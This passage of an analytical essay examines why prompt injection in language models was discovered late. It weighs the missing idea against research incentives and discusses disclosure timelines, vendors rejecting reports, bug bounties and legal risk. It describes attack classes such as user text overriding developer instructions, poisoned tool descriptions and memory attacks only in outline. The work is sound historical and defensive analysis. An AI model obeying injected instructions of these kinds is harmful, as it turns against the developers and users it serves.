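The absence of disclosures in this sample may understate researchers' willingness to report flaws. Most of the papers describe attacks on models that anyone can download, such as BERT, and it is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw in such a model. Lent and colleagues also searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", but not "prompt injection", and left out papers without peer review. They may therefore have missed the researchers most likely to contact a company. For example, Greshake and colleagues reported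 their findings to vendors, as did Cohen and colleagues.

The choice of target may matter more for foresight than the missing disclosures. A researcher testing a downloaded classifier controls all of its input and so has no reason to ask who else can write to it. That question does arise with a deployed product, but testing one is harder. Lent and colleagues note that security researchers are expected to get consent before testing a system on another company's servers but can usually test software on their own computers without it. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models ran only on OpenAI's servers.

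The two communities' separate venues were probably not the main problem, because security researchers did not do much better in their own venues. The 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted came from top security conferences, and four fifths of them used benchmarks. Jia and colleagues were security researchers and still left instructions off their list, and Schneier had not considered prompt injection before September 2022.

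Practitioners paid little attention to either group. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why anyone should prioritise adversarial examples when so many more common attacks already got past detection. His doubt was reasonable for adversarial examples, but a company that shared it might also have ignored the people most likely to notice a new weakness in language models.

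### Private reports without a public warning

Coordinated disclosure works best for a flaw in one product, because the supplier can write a patch and customers need to know little more than which version to install. Prompt injection affected everyone who had built an application on GPT-3, and OpenAI had no patch to offer. Lent and colleagues point out that a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining or have no complete fix, so the supplier has to give users guidance on managing the risk. Preamble reported the attack to OpenAI in May 2022, but other developers got no such guidance until it became public in September.

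Delaying disclosure of a vulnerability helps defenders only if a fix is on its way. The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers move faster than defenders. Lent and colleagues cite a report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. Preamble or OpenAI could have warned developers, without publishing any examples, that a user's text might override their instructions, although an attack this simple would have been easy to work out from the warning.

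Lent and colleagues recommend contacting the supplier 60 to 90 days before publication. On that timetable, Preamble's report would have become public between 2 July and 1 August 2022, six to ten weeks before Willison named the attack. The earlier warning would have helped anyone about to launch a product, but those weeks are a small part of the discovery gap.

### What companies gain and lose

A company that releases a new capability first can win customers, while much of the harm from an attack falls on the people who use the product. This gives the company a reason not to search thoroughly for weaknesses before launch. When OpenAI made its instruction-tuned models the default in January 2022, it acknowledged that they might become "more susceptible to misuse if instructed to produce unsafe outputs". OpenAI was warning about users who ask for harmful material, and did not mention outsiders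 who give instructions through someone else's application.

After 2022, commercial pressure no longer seems to have stopped companies from foreseeing the risk of prompt injection, but it appears to have affected how they responded. OpenAI's testers found prompt injection in plugins before launch, and Anthropic warned about it on the day it released computer use. Both companies still released the products, with restrictions or advice to users.

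Companies have also turned down reports from outside researchers. OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory, calling it a model safety issue. Google classified Cohen and colleagues' worm as intended behaviour, and four vendors rejected all five of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports about poisoned tool descriptions. Some of these decisions are defensible, because the maker of a software library cannot retrain the model that runs on it. But a rejected report usually brings no public advisory or reward, so the researcher has less reason to send another. Rehberger still came back a month later with a more serious demonstration.

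Many software companies offer bug bounties, which are payments for reports of security flaws. Lent and colleagues observe that bounties and public rankings make disclosure prestigious in ordinary security research. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend bounty programmes with clear rules for AI systems, partly because they would give academics a way to test real products. Such programmes would probably help more with individual flaws than with new classes. Sponsors normally pay for flaws in their own products, so someone who notices a weakness shared by every product may have no obvious sponsor. If a programme excludes model behaviour, a researcher may earn nothing for reporting even a serious prompt injection.

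Legal risk also deters researchers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Lent and colleagues stress that this is a policy, not a law, so some of the research may still be illegal even if nobody prosecutes it. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. A researcher without a lawyer might reasonably prefer to attack a downloaded model such as BERT rather than a company's deployed system.

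### Incentives or a missing idea

Preamble's history is good evidence that more than incentives delayed the discovery of prompt injection. McHugh and his colleagues founded the company in March 2021 to make AI systems secure, so they had a strong incentive to find new kinds of attack. They had also worked with early versions of GPT-3. But their early tests focused on whether models leaked their training data, and they did not find prompt injection until 14 months after founding the company, about three months after OpenAI made the instruction-tuned models the default. McHugh argues that instruction tuning created the vulnerability. A weaker form probably existed before, but the timing fits his account fairly well.

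The work of adversarial NLP's critics is also evidence for the missing-idea explanation. Gilmer and colleagues had rejected the rule about small changes, but they still thought of an attack as a way to cause a wrong label. Goodfellow, one of those colleagues, had also co-written the paper on adversarial reprogramming, in which the attacker gives a network a new task. He had both halves of the idea in 2018, though no model he could have tried it on followed instructions well. Branch and colleagues carried out the attack itself but still described it as an adversarial example.

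Incentives are a better explanation of who found prompt injection. In a rough count, Lent and colleagues found 2,782 papers on NLP security from 2020 to 2024, so many people had relevant skills. In 2019, some of them had imagined an altered web page controlling a home assistant. But in the months after instruction-tuned models became the default, a small company and a Twitter user found and publicised prompt injection. The specialists had plenty of publishable work to do on classifiers.

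Warnings about later capabilities came faster, but it's unclear whether the idea or the incentives sped them up, because both arrived together. After September 2022, researchers knew what to look for. They also knew that a good demonstration could make them famous, and security companies had a new threat to sell protection against. One drawback of these rewards is that a new name attracts more attention than another example of an old problem. Invariant Labs and Trail of Bits gave the same weakness in tool descriptions two different names, and Tenet promoted a new route for indirect injection as a new class. Someone who reads only the announcements could easily overestimate how many kinds of attack there are.

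Two later cases help separate the explanations a little. Iqbal and colleagues had published the idea behind poisoned tool descriptions before MCP existed, but nobody reported the problem in MCP until about four months after its launch, so publishing the idea was not enough. The forged click in Claude for Chrome used an old web weakness. Security companies had strong reasons to examine the product, but they took months to report the first related flaw. Anthropic had tested for prompt injection before release. Perhaps the interest in prompt injection drew attention away from ordinary code, although some of the faulty code may also have been new.

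The missing capability and the missing idea probably explain most of the delay up to January 2022, and incentives probably explain more of the seven months after that. Better incentives might have brought the discovery forward to the spring of 2022, or made Preamble's finding public that summer. They probably would not have led to the discovery in 2019, when Wallace and colleagues had a scenario with an attacker and a web page but no model that followed instructions.
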